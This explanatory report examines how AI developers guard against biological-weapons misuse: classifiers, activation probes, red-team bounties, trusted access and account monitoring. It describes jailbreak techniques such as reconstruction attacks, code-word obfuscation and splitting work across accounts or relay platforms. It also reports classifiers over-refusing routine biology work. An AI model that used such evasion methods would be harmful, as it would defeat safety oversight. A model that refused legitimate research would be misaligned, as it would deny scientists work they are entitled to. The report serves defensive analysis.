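Refusal training can only use attacks that people or an automated attacker have already found, however large the attacker's training run. People start looking for new attacks on the day a model is released. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

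Greater capability alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because it has brought little robustness. GPT-6 Luna, which had newer training, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test OpenAI used for its High threshold in biology, yet it resisted about 73% of the fixed biology attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted at most about 10%. Some of the difference comes from the choice of targets, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

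The same model reads the attacker's prompt and determines whether to refuse, so a prompt that successfully disguises the purpose of a request defeats this safeguard entirely. A separate system can judge the answer without also having to help the user. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same attack.

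## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A classifier takes the user's prompt, the assistant's answer or both together, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the developer's software blocks the exchange.

The developer chooses the classifier's threshold to balance missed attacks against false positives. The classifier uses computing power on every conversation, including the great majority that have nothing to do with weapons.

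### Filters trained on written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to permit and to forbid. The training has four steps:

1. Staff write the rules. A published example on chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry.
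2. A helpful-only model writes prompts for every category, together with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Language models translate and reword these examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks.
4. The researchers fine-tune language models on the results, adding other harmless text to reduce false positives.

A developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples. Anthropic did much the same when it narrowed Fable 5's biology restrictions in August 2026. But the classifier learns from dangerous conversations written by a language model, which may differ from real ones. Anthropic had this problem with one of its training-data filters, which did well on artificial documents but badly on real ones.

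The original system uses two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the assistant answers. It also blocks attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who had not seen the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, and it has to work while the assistant is writing because users expect to see text as the model produces it. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tested how quickly a later version stopped answers and found that harmful information appeared before the cut-off in only about 1.2% of attacks.

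### Testing the first filters

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne to look for a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimate that these participants together spent around 4,700 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

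None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives, though nine met that standard on more than six questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict for a real product. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the result was due to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

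The researchers then replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to compare the layers. Only about 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, because many red-teamers had altered their questions so much that even this model no longer gave the forbidden information. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The refusal training dated from 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that newer training does considerably better.

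To make the system usable, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. They tested this version with a rule set on chemical weapons and about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the work, reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

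These figures apply only to chemical weapons, though people often quote them for the method in general. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader rule set that includes biology, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Even with the chemical rules, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for people with ordinary chemistry questions than for other users.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public test a classifier-guarded model on chemical-weapons questions for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. Four succeeded, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

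The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could study them. The demonstration was harder in that participants had only seven days, a limit a real attacker would not have.

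### Partial success

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the original bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still show a concerning gap.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why partial success may not be enough for a long project. Suppose a project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the most successful red-teamer, they assume that the classifiers let through full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then:

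0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% with an unprotected model (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰).

The researchers call this an illustration, since real steps are not independent and someone who fails can ask again. The result also depends heavily on the number of steps. With five, the chance falls from 77% to 27%, which is a useful reduction but hardly a barrier. Partial jailbreaks are therefore a bigger concern with trained biologists, who may need a model's help for only a few steps, than with novices, who need it throughout.

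### Reading answers in context

Further testing at Anthropic revealed two kinds of attack that got past the separate input and output classifiers (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, and the model puts them back together. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer, for instance by replacing sensitive terms with innocent ones. The output classifier never sees the prompt, so it may not be able to tell what the innocent terms stand for.

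Both tricks also tend to make the model's answers worse. On a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Another lowered it only to 49%. Given this difference, Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find disguises that preserve even more of the model's ability.

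The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. An answer about food flavourings looks harmless unless it is read with the prompt that defined "food flavouring" as a code word for a chemical. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But a larger model now had to read the answers too, which made the system 50% more expensive than the old pair of classifiers.

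### A cheaper first stage

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. When the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, the mistake usually adds some computing time but does not cause a refusal, so the developer can make this classifier very sensitive.

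In their version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the large classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Together with a newer large classifier and more efficient software, this reduced compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

However, if the first stage of a cascade misses an attack, the attack never reaches the second stage. The researchers set the first stage's threshold so that its small classifier would flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected, but they could not calibrate it on attacks that nobody had invented yet.

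### Probes on the model's activations

By then the first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. To reduce it, Cunningham and colleagues used the assistant's own activations, which the model has to calculate anyway. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them and estimates the probability of harm after each token:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of the current token's activations from all the layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from the list *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

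A single odd word can produce a high score, and one high score is enough to cut off an answer. The researchers therefore average the total (before σ converts it) over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that the probe gives a high estimate only when signs of harm persist. In use, they replace this with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

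Labelling whole conversations creates another problem. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training towards the tokens where the probe predicts harm most strongly. This lets the probe rate the opening as harmless without penalty, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Smoothing and weighting each improved the results, and combining them worked best.

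On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as the large separate classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. This is evidence for combining safeguards that fail independently. The researchers chose the best weights for the average using the same data they used to report the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

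Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence the model's output more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but the researchers tested the probe by itself only on attacks that people had already written against other systems.

The final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. It then decides whether to block them using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Anthropic estimates that protecting Claude Opus 4 with this system would add roughly 1% to the computation required.

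### How the four systems held up

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four systems for rewards of up to $25,000 to $35,000. The red-teamers had to find one strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The grading worked as follows:

1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. Language models turn those answers into a scoring guide that lists the key information.
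3. Language models check how much of that information appears in the attacker's answer. It passes if it earns at least half of the unprotected model's score.

An attack that passes on more than five of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability. This partly answers Willison's objection, because an attack no longer has to work on every question to count. The grading measures how closely an answer resembles the one the unprotected model would have given, and that answer may be wrong. In the earlier bounty, some red-teamers also earned points with very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed details.

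| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Reported discovery time | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 hours (average of four universal attacks) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 hours (one universal attack) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 hours (average of high-risk vulnerabilities) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
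| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 hours (one high-risk vulnerability) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the table, a universal attack is one that passed on all eight questions, and computing use is scaled so that the separate classifiers equal 100. The discovery times are the red-teamers' own estimates. They cover different kinds of attack, so they are weak evidence of which system was hardest to break.

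The apparent steady progress in discovery rates rests on very few events. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, and people found vulnerabilities independently at a constant rate, it would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time because it received fewer queries. Anthropic also changed the test for the two later systems by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving red-teamers sample questions with scoring guides. Those changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest.

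Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had found four in 695,000 queries to the older classifiers, or about one in every 174,000. At that rate, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none in 198,000 queries to the older system, so the test is consistent with a large improvement but can't establish it.

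A bounty can miss attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding an attack that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the same experts attacked the final system.

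The reduction in compute is much more certain, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone happened to find an attack. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, compared with the older system in the same red-teaming tests. Anthropic reports a fall of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% refused by the chemical-weapons classifiers of early 2025. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic, in which a system records what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

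### What a 0.05% flag rate means

A rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, which most users would never notice. But dangerous requests are so rare that nearly all flags can still be mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot handles a billion exchanges, of which 100 are truly harmful (both numbers are invented). A classifier that flags 0.05% of exchanges, the rate Anthropic measured, would produce 500,000 flags. Even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges, 499,900 flags would be false, so only one flag in 5,000 would be correct. If reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false flags and none of the correct ones, about 5,000 false flags would remain alongside the 100 correct ones.

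Half a million mistaken flags among a billion exchanges may be acceptable if the developer only blocks the flagged answers, since blocking one answer does little harm. Suspending an account or alerting the police over a single flag would not be reasonable, because one flag is weak evidence about a person. Repeated flags on the same account are more informative.

An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher false-positive rate for some users. If 1% of exchanges concern biology or chemistry and all the false positives occur there, the rate in those exchanges is 5%, a hundred times the average and high enough to interrupt many of an agent's longer jobs. The 0.05% figure also comes from a much narrower rule set than the one Fable 5 had at launch.

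Developers can't tell from the flag rate how many harmful exchanges the classifier missed. In the illustration, a classifier that missed all 100 would have almost the same flag rate as one that caught them all. Developers therefore have to estimate misses by red-teaming, and these estimates are uncertain.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute followed by one that takes more, but its first check tests for something different. Its earlier o3 and o4-mini models had a single "safety-focused reasoning monitor" that looked for prompts about dangerous materials and told the model to withhold advice, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. For ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI described two tiers of protection that run on all its traffic.

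Cunningham and colleagues explain that OpenAI's first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. A classifier that uses more compute then examines the exchanges about biology. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt.

A topic filter should catch nearly all openly biological requests, even those that sound respectable, because it is easier to tell whether a text concerns biology than whether it is dangerous. But it sends every biologist's work to the second tier, and it could miss a request whose wording hides the subject. A first stage trained on jailbreaks is more likely to catch disguised requests, but it may pass a dangerous question asked in plain scientific language. Nobody has published a test of the two designs against the same attackers.

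OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent also sets out the categories behind the monitor. OpenAI divides biological content into three main groups:

- Biological weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.
- High-risk dual use covers any help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or release a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this group includes work on vaccines and treatments.
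- Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI uses the same categories to train the model and to identify accounts for human review. This keeps the two safeguards consistent, but anything the categories leave out is a gap in both.

OpenAI built these protections around two kinds of attacker: novices trying to make a known biological weapon, and experts who want help creating, modifying or using one. It concluded that either would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that this makes detection feasible. A classifier that misses some requests could still expose an attacker who has to keep coming back. OpenAI goes further, claiming that with the safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm by the routes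 in its threat model. Some of the evidence for this is in an internal report that the company keeps private because the details could help attackers.

The monitor is separate from the model, and OpenAI can switch it off for approved testers, as it did in April 2026 when SecureBio evaluated two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The monitor can greatly hinder users who have it switched on. In BioSecBench-Refusal, OpenAI's filter blocked routine tasks. Those results are consistent with the very low rates Anthropic reports for its classifiers, because the benchmark contains only biology, while most ordinary traffic is about something else.

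### Open-source classifiers

Outsiders usually can't test a developer's classifiers separately from its other safeguards, because it is hard to tell which layer blocked a request. But anyone can download and test an open-source classifier, and a company that runs an open-weight model might use one as its main protection.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six open-source classifiers on 33 concealed hazards and 40 routine tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal. LatchBio pasted the contents of the data files into the prompt, ran each task three times and took the majority verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 76%, but blocked 55% of the routine tasks. Nvidia's Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the hazards.

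Overall accuracy is a misleading way to rank these systems. Llama Guard 4 classified about 58% of the tasks correctly, but a classifier that blocked nothing would have scored 55%, because more than half of the tasks were harmless.

Mistral's new classifier, Shieldstral, gives a score and lets the user choose the threshold. LatchBio gave it a written biosecurity policy. On average, it rated the routine tasks as more dangerous than the hazards, so no threshold could produce a good result. At its most aggressive setting, it caught 24% of the hazards and blocked more than half of the legitimate work.

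The classifiers often gave the wrong reason even when their verdict was right. Across the tests, Llama Guard 4 applied the category that includes biological weapons 34 times to legitimate research and three times to real hazards. It flagged most of the hazards as abuse of computer code. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard usually mentioned dual use in its reasoning but still classified the content as harmless in 84% of the hazard trials. On long genetic sequences, WildGuard sometimes stopped giving verdicts and kept repeating the same phrase.

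The test was hard for general-purpose classifiers, which processed each request only once and had no tools for analysing the files. LatchBio says the results do not describe the large developers' complete safety systems. The results do show that a company can't protect a biology model simply by adding a classifier designed for general harms.

A classifier built for biology can do much better on a narrow task. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Peking University, introduced BioSafe-Guard, a small language model that had already trained on biomedical papers. The team fine-tuned it on 300 requests to design toxic proteins and 300 to design harmless ones. It blocked 98.9% of 631 new toxin requests and wrongly blocked 1.0% of a set of 300 harmless requests. When the team put Llama Guard 3 in front of a model that almost never refused by itself,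 the combination refused about 84% of the toxin requests, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 11.3% of the harmless ones.

BioSafe-Guard's detection rate fell to 92.0% when the researchers disguised the requests as legitimate research. The share of requests it missed rose about sevenfold, from 1.1% to 8.0%. Nobody adapted the requests in response to the classifier's behavior, as the red-teamers in Anthropic's bounties did. The classifier's own developers created the test, and it covered only toxins, which, unlike some viruses, do not spread from person to person.

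The same study shows that a narrow test can hide false positives. Quan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same examples but started from a model without biomedical training. It blocked 0.7% of the 300 harmless protein requests, slightly fewer than BioSafe-Guard. But when they put it in front of Gemini 3 Flash and asked ordinary biology exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 94.0% to 55.5%. With BioSafe-Guard, the score fell only to 93.2%.

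Output classifiers also struggle when the dangerous part of an answer is a protein sequence rather than instructions. Quan and colleagues used specialised biology software to identify model-written protein sequences that looked realistic and toxic, then asked five language models to judge the same outputs as text. The best model recognised only 17.5% of them. Some of those sequences may be harmless, because the software's predictions are not laboratory results. Even so, a classifier that reads answers as language can get little information from a string of letters for amino acids, and the specialised software is too slow and expensive to run on every answer as a model writes it.

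## Restricting access and monitoring accounts

A vaccine developer and an attacker may type the same request, and a classifier that uses only the text can't distinguish between them. AI developers therefore also restrict who can use their most capable models and look for patterns in each account's activity over time. This requires knowing who users are, where they work and what they have asked before.

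### One model at two levels of protection

A developer with a new model can withhold it, release it only to vetted organisations, or release it to everyone with either stricter safeguards or the usual ones. Withholding a model prevents misuse unless someone steals the weights, but nobody outside the company benefits from the model. Releasing it to vetted organisations brings some of the benefit and shows the developer where the safeguards obstruct legitimate work. It reveals much less about misuse, because a small, vetted group will probably include no attackers.

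Anthropic used several of these options in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. It later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In June it released the next model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, was available only to vetted users.

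Anthropic planned to lift the safeguards by field. For biologists in its first access programme, it would remove the restrictions on biology and chemistry but keep those on hacking, so anyone wrongly approved would still not have access to everything the model can do.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 follow the same arrangement. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents, Fable 5.2, the public version, scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The difference is small, but most of those tasks may not have involved restricted biology. For protein design, which is restricted, Anthropic reports a score for Mythos (85.1%) but not for Fable, so it remains unclear how much the safeguards hinder the scientists who most need the model.

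At the June launch, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. But according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models in late August while the company set up the programme with the US government. The government had already overridden a developer's choice of who gets access, when its export controls took Mythos 5 away from vetted users too. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

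### How trusted access works

Trusted access programmes give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI, which has described its procedure in the most detail, runs one programme for its ordinary models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the best of ten attempts by the model at designing RNA sequences ranked around the 84th percentile when compared with 57 earlier scores from human experts.

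An organisation gets GPT-Rosalind in four steps, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*:

1. A verified member with authority to represent the organisation applies, completes the checks on the organisation and describes the research and its intended use.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which tier of access the organisation qualifies for.
3. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates the model for a particular workspace.
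4. The administrator gives the model to approved individuals. Other members of the workspace do not get it automatically.

The lower tier, Discovery, covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses an older model with its own safeguards. The higher tier, Research, supports frontier biology with a newer model and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users, which makes sense if the further review reliably keeps out bad actors. An attacker who passed it would get the more capable model with less monitoring.

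OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the rules of the programme for ordinary models. Applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching, but a customer may do only the work described in its application. The form includes questions about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend customers without a refund.

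These terms move part of the monitoring from the developer to the customer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this at a company event in June. He said people in pharmaceutical companies handle dangerous biological material all the time under their own protocols, so "we can piggyback on those protocols", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Such a company already has safety officers and locked laboratories, and its managers know the staff, while a developer looking at prompts has none of this information.

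Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes the program's safeguards as "more permissive for biology-related work", which suggests that the models still refuse some requests from vetted users. That would fit SecureBio's advice to give verified scientists access to dual-use methods but withhold the most dangerous topics from nearly everyone. Google DeepMind also vets users for advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times, which doesn't explain how.

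| Programme | Who can apply | What vetted users get | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | For Mythos models, 30 days of stored conversations by default |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a suitable research mission | Ordinary OpenAI models for approved biology work | Customer's own controls; misuse reports within 24 hours |
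| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Eligible organisations | An older specialised model for everyday research | Stricter monitoring than in the Research tier |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | The newest specialised model for frontier biology | Approved individuals only; internal work only |
| Google DeepMind's programme | Users it has vetted | Advanced capabilities | General monitoring of accounts |

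OpenAI runs other programmes for narrower groups. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers select institutions a less restricted service and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends access to vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

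This vetting establishes who applicants are and where they work, which is weak evidence of what they intend. It should keep out a novice with no institution, but it does much less to stop a trained scientist with a real job who intends harm, and who could make the best use of an unrestricted model. OpenAI treats a false statement on its form as a breach of contract, which is unlikely to deter someone prepared to kill people, though it may worry a company with assets to lose.

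### Small laboratories and researchers abroad

Requirements of this kind will tend to favour institutions that already have lawyers and compliance staff. A large drug company can easily name an insider-threat lead, but in a university group of five, the professor who applies may also supervise everyone's access, including their own. OpenAI's terms also make customers liable for third-party claims arising from misuse, and a start-up may be less able to accept that liability than Amgen or Moderna, which are both GPT-Rosalind customers.

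Lowering the access requirements for small groups would be risky, because oversight may be weakest there. It might be better for universities or funders to provide supervision for many small laboratories. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for universities with an Enterprise agreement, whose researchers apply through the university's administrator.

Cost is a separate obstacle, and developers have done more to address it. Anthropic has a plan for heads of academic and non-profit laboratories, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 of credits per project, though the credits don't lift the restrictions on biology.

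Researchers outside the United States have waited longer for access. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified US companies and institutions in April 2026, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Its separate plan for academic laboratories is still limited to US universities. A laboratory elsewhere must get access through an organisation with a business agreement, even if it studies diseases that rarely reach the United States.

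Andy Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under Obama, argues that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons, so developers should deny their researchers any access to these models. He makes the argument in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

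Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Most were civilian science, although some had dual-use potential. A national ban would therefore mostly affect civilian researchers. But in one of Anthropic's misuse cases, a grant application described its researchers as civilians even though the work was linked to a military research institute. If a foreign institution can disguise its staff like this, checking individuals there is harder than checking them at home, and Weber's rule looks less crude than it first appears. The case for the rule is strongest for the few models that give experts real uplift, and weak for models that mainly help with ordinary biology.

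Developers may also have an interest in who gets access. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has its own laboratory for physical experiments and wants to find treatments for rare diseases. Anthropic says it is concentrating on needs that industry would not address. Even so, it does biology itself while deciding which other biologists can use its best model, and no outside body hears their appeals.

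### Watching accounts over time

Monitoring continues after vetted users get access, and it also covers ordinary users whom nobody has vetted. Automated systems flag suspicious exchanges, software collects the flags for each account, and human investigators read the worst cases. They can restrict the account, ban it or refer it to the authorities. At Google DeepMind, Dawn Bloxwich leads a team that investigates suspicious activity across the company's models.

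Flags are more informative when they are added up for each account. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges, close to the rate Anthropic measured, and a typical user has 1,000 exchanges a month. If the mistakes are independent, this user gets half a flag a month on average, and only about one such user in 6,000 gets five or more. An account with ten flags would stand out. But if the classifier wrongly flags 5% of a virologist's exchanges, the virologist will collect about 50 flags a month. Biologists can therefore have counts as high as attackers do, so reviewers have to read the exchanges to judge what the person was trying to do. Reviewers can interpret the flags more easily if vetting has shown that the account belongs to, for example, a vaccine laboratory.

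Even reading the conversations may not settle the matter. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says actors rarely ask a model outright to build a biological weapon.

The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show both the value of monitoring and its limits. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers kept the researcher away from the stronger models, and the weaker ones mostly helped with data analysis and study design. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited. Although the company was assessing its own product, the case is at least an example of a fallback working over a long project, which single-question tests can't provide.

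In another case, according to Singh, a customer used Claude Opus 5 to prepare a grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The proposal was about how certain viruses evade the immune system, and the classifier did not block it because it described the research as a way to weaken the viruses. The account belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen customers and hid their identities. Counting flags per account works only if each account corresponds to one person, and here investigators had to separate one customer's project from everyone else's.

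Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. The ban did not last in the case of the military-linked proposal, whose user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically passed any prompt Claude rejected to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic and its partners took down the relay networks, but the operator came back with new identities.

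Unlike a ban, a referral to police or intelligence services may establish whether a suspect has bought equipment or materials, since the developer sees only the conversations. But a mistaken referral can seriously harm an innocent scientist. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions from the public because exposure could jeopardise legitimate research. Its report, covered in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, said the cases "cannot concretely demonstrate" any future use in weapons. The findings still met some scepticism, The Korea Times reports, and outsiders can't check them while the names and techniques stay secret.

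### The reported ChatGPT cases

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had begun asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model the previous summer. According to Digital Trends, experts in biology and terrorism later examined some of the conversations and judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges.

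By 2024, OpenAI had reportedly found in internal tests that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. In 2025, employees predicted that the model might soon give meaningful help to someone with fairly limited training. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it trains its models to handle dual-use biological requests safely and continuously monitors for signs of abuse.

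The reported cases are good evidence that people ask such questions and that some worrying answers got past the safeguards in place at the time. They don't reliably show how many people want to make a weapon, because novelists, students and people testing the chatbot's limits ask about poisons too. Hundreds of users is also a tiny share of ChatGPT's audience, and an accurate answer doesn't necessarily provide uplift. Digital Trends doesn't report what share of the conversations the experts read, how OpenAI chose them or how many users kept returning with practical follow-up questions. It mentions bans but no referrals to the police.

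Published misuse cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new rather than typical, so nobody can calculate a misuse rate from them. It found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. That is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period its report covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

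Undetected misuse is the larger gap. An attacker can split a project so that no single conversation or account looks alarming. Suppose a project run from one account would produce eight flags on average, flags arrive independently, and reviewers examine any account with at least five. Reviewers would examine that account about 90% of the time. If the attacker spread the work evenly over ten accounts, the chance that any of them would reach five flags is about 1.4%. The developer can try to connect the accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar text, but resellers hide some of these clues.

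Anthropic has seen people in other fields split harmful work across sessions and accounts. One group in Yemen developed missile software across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. An Iranian actor ran malware projects through free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine in ten of that actor's openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller pieces. Splitting tasks should work at least as well in biology, where the pieces look more like normal research.

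Splitting work between companies is even harder to detect because each company sees only its own part. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, partly to design explosives. In biology, the platform behind the military-linked proposal automatically sent prompts that Claude rejected to other developers' models. Anthropic discovered this arrangement, but a developer may see no sign of similar ones.

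### Stored conversations and privacy

A developer can connect a user's conversations from different weeks only if it keeps records of them. Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers. A classifier can still block a request from such a customer in real time, but investigators have no past conversations to review.

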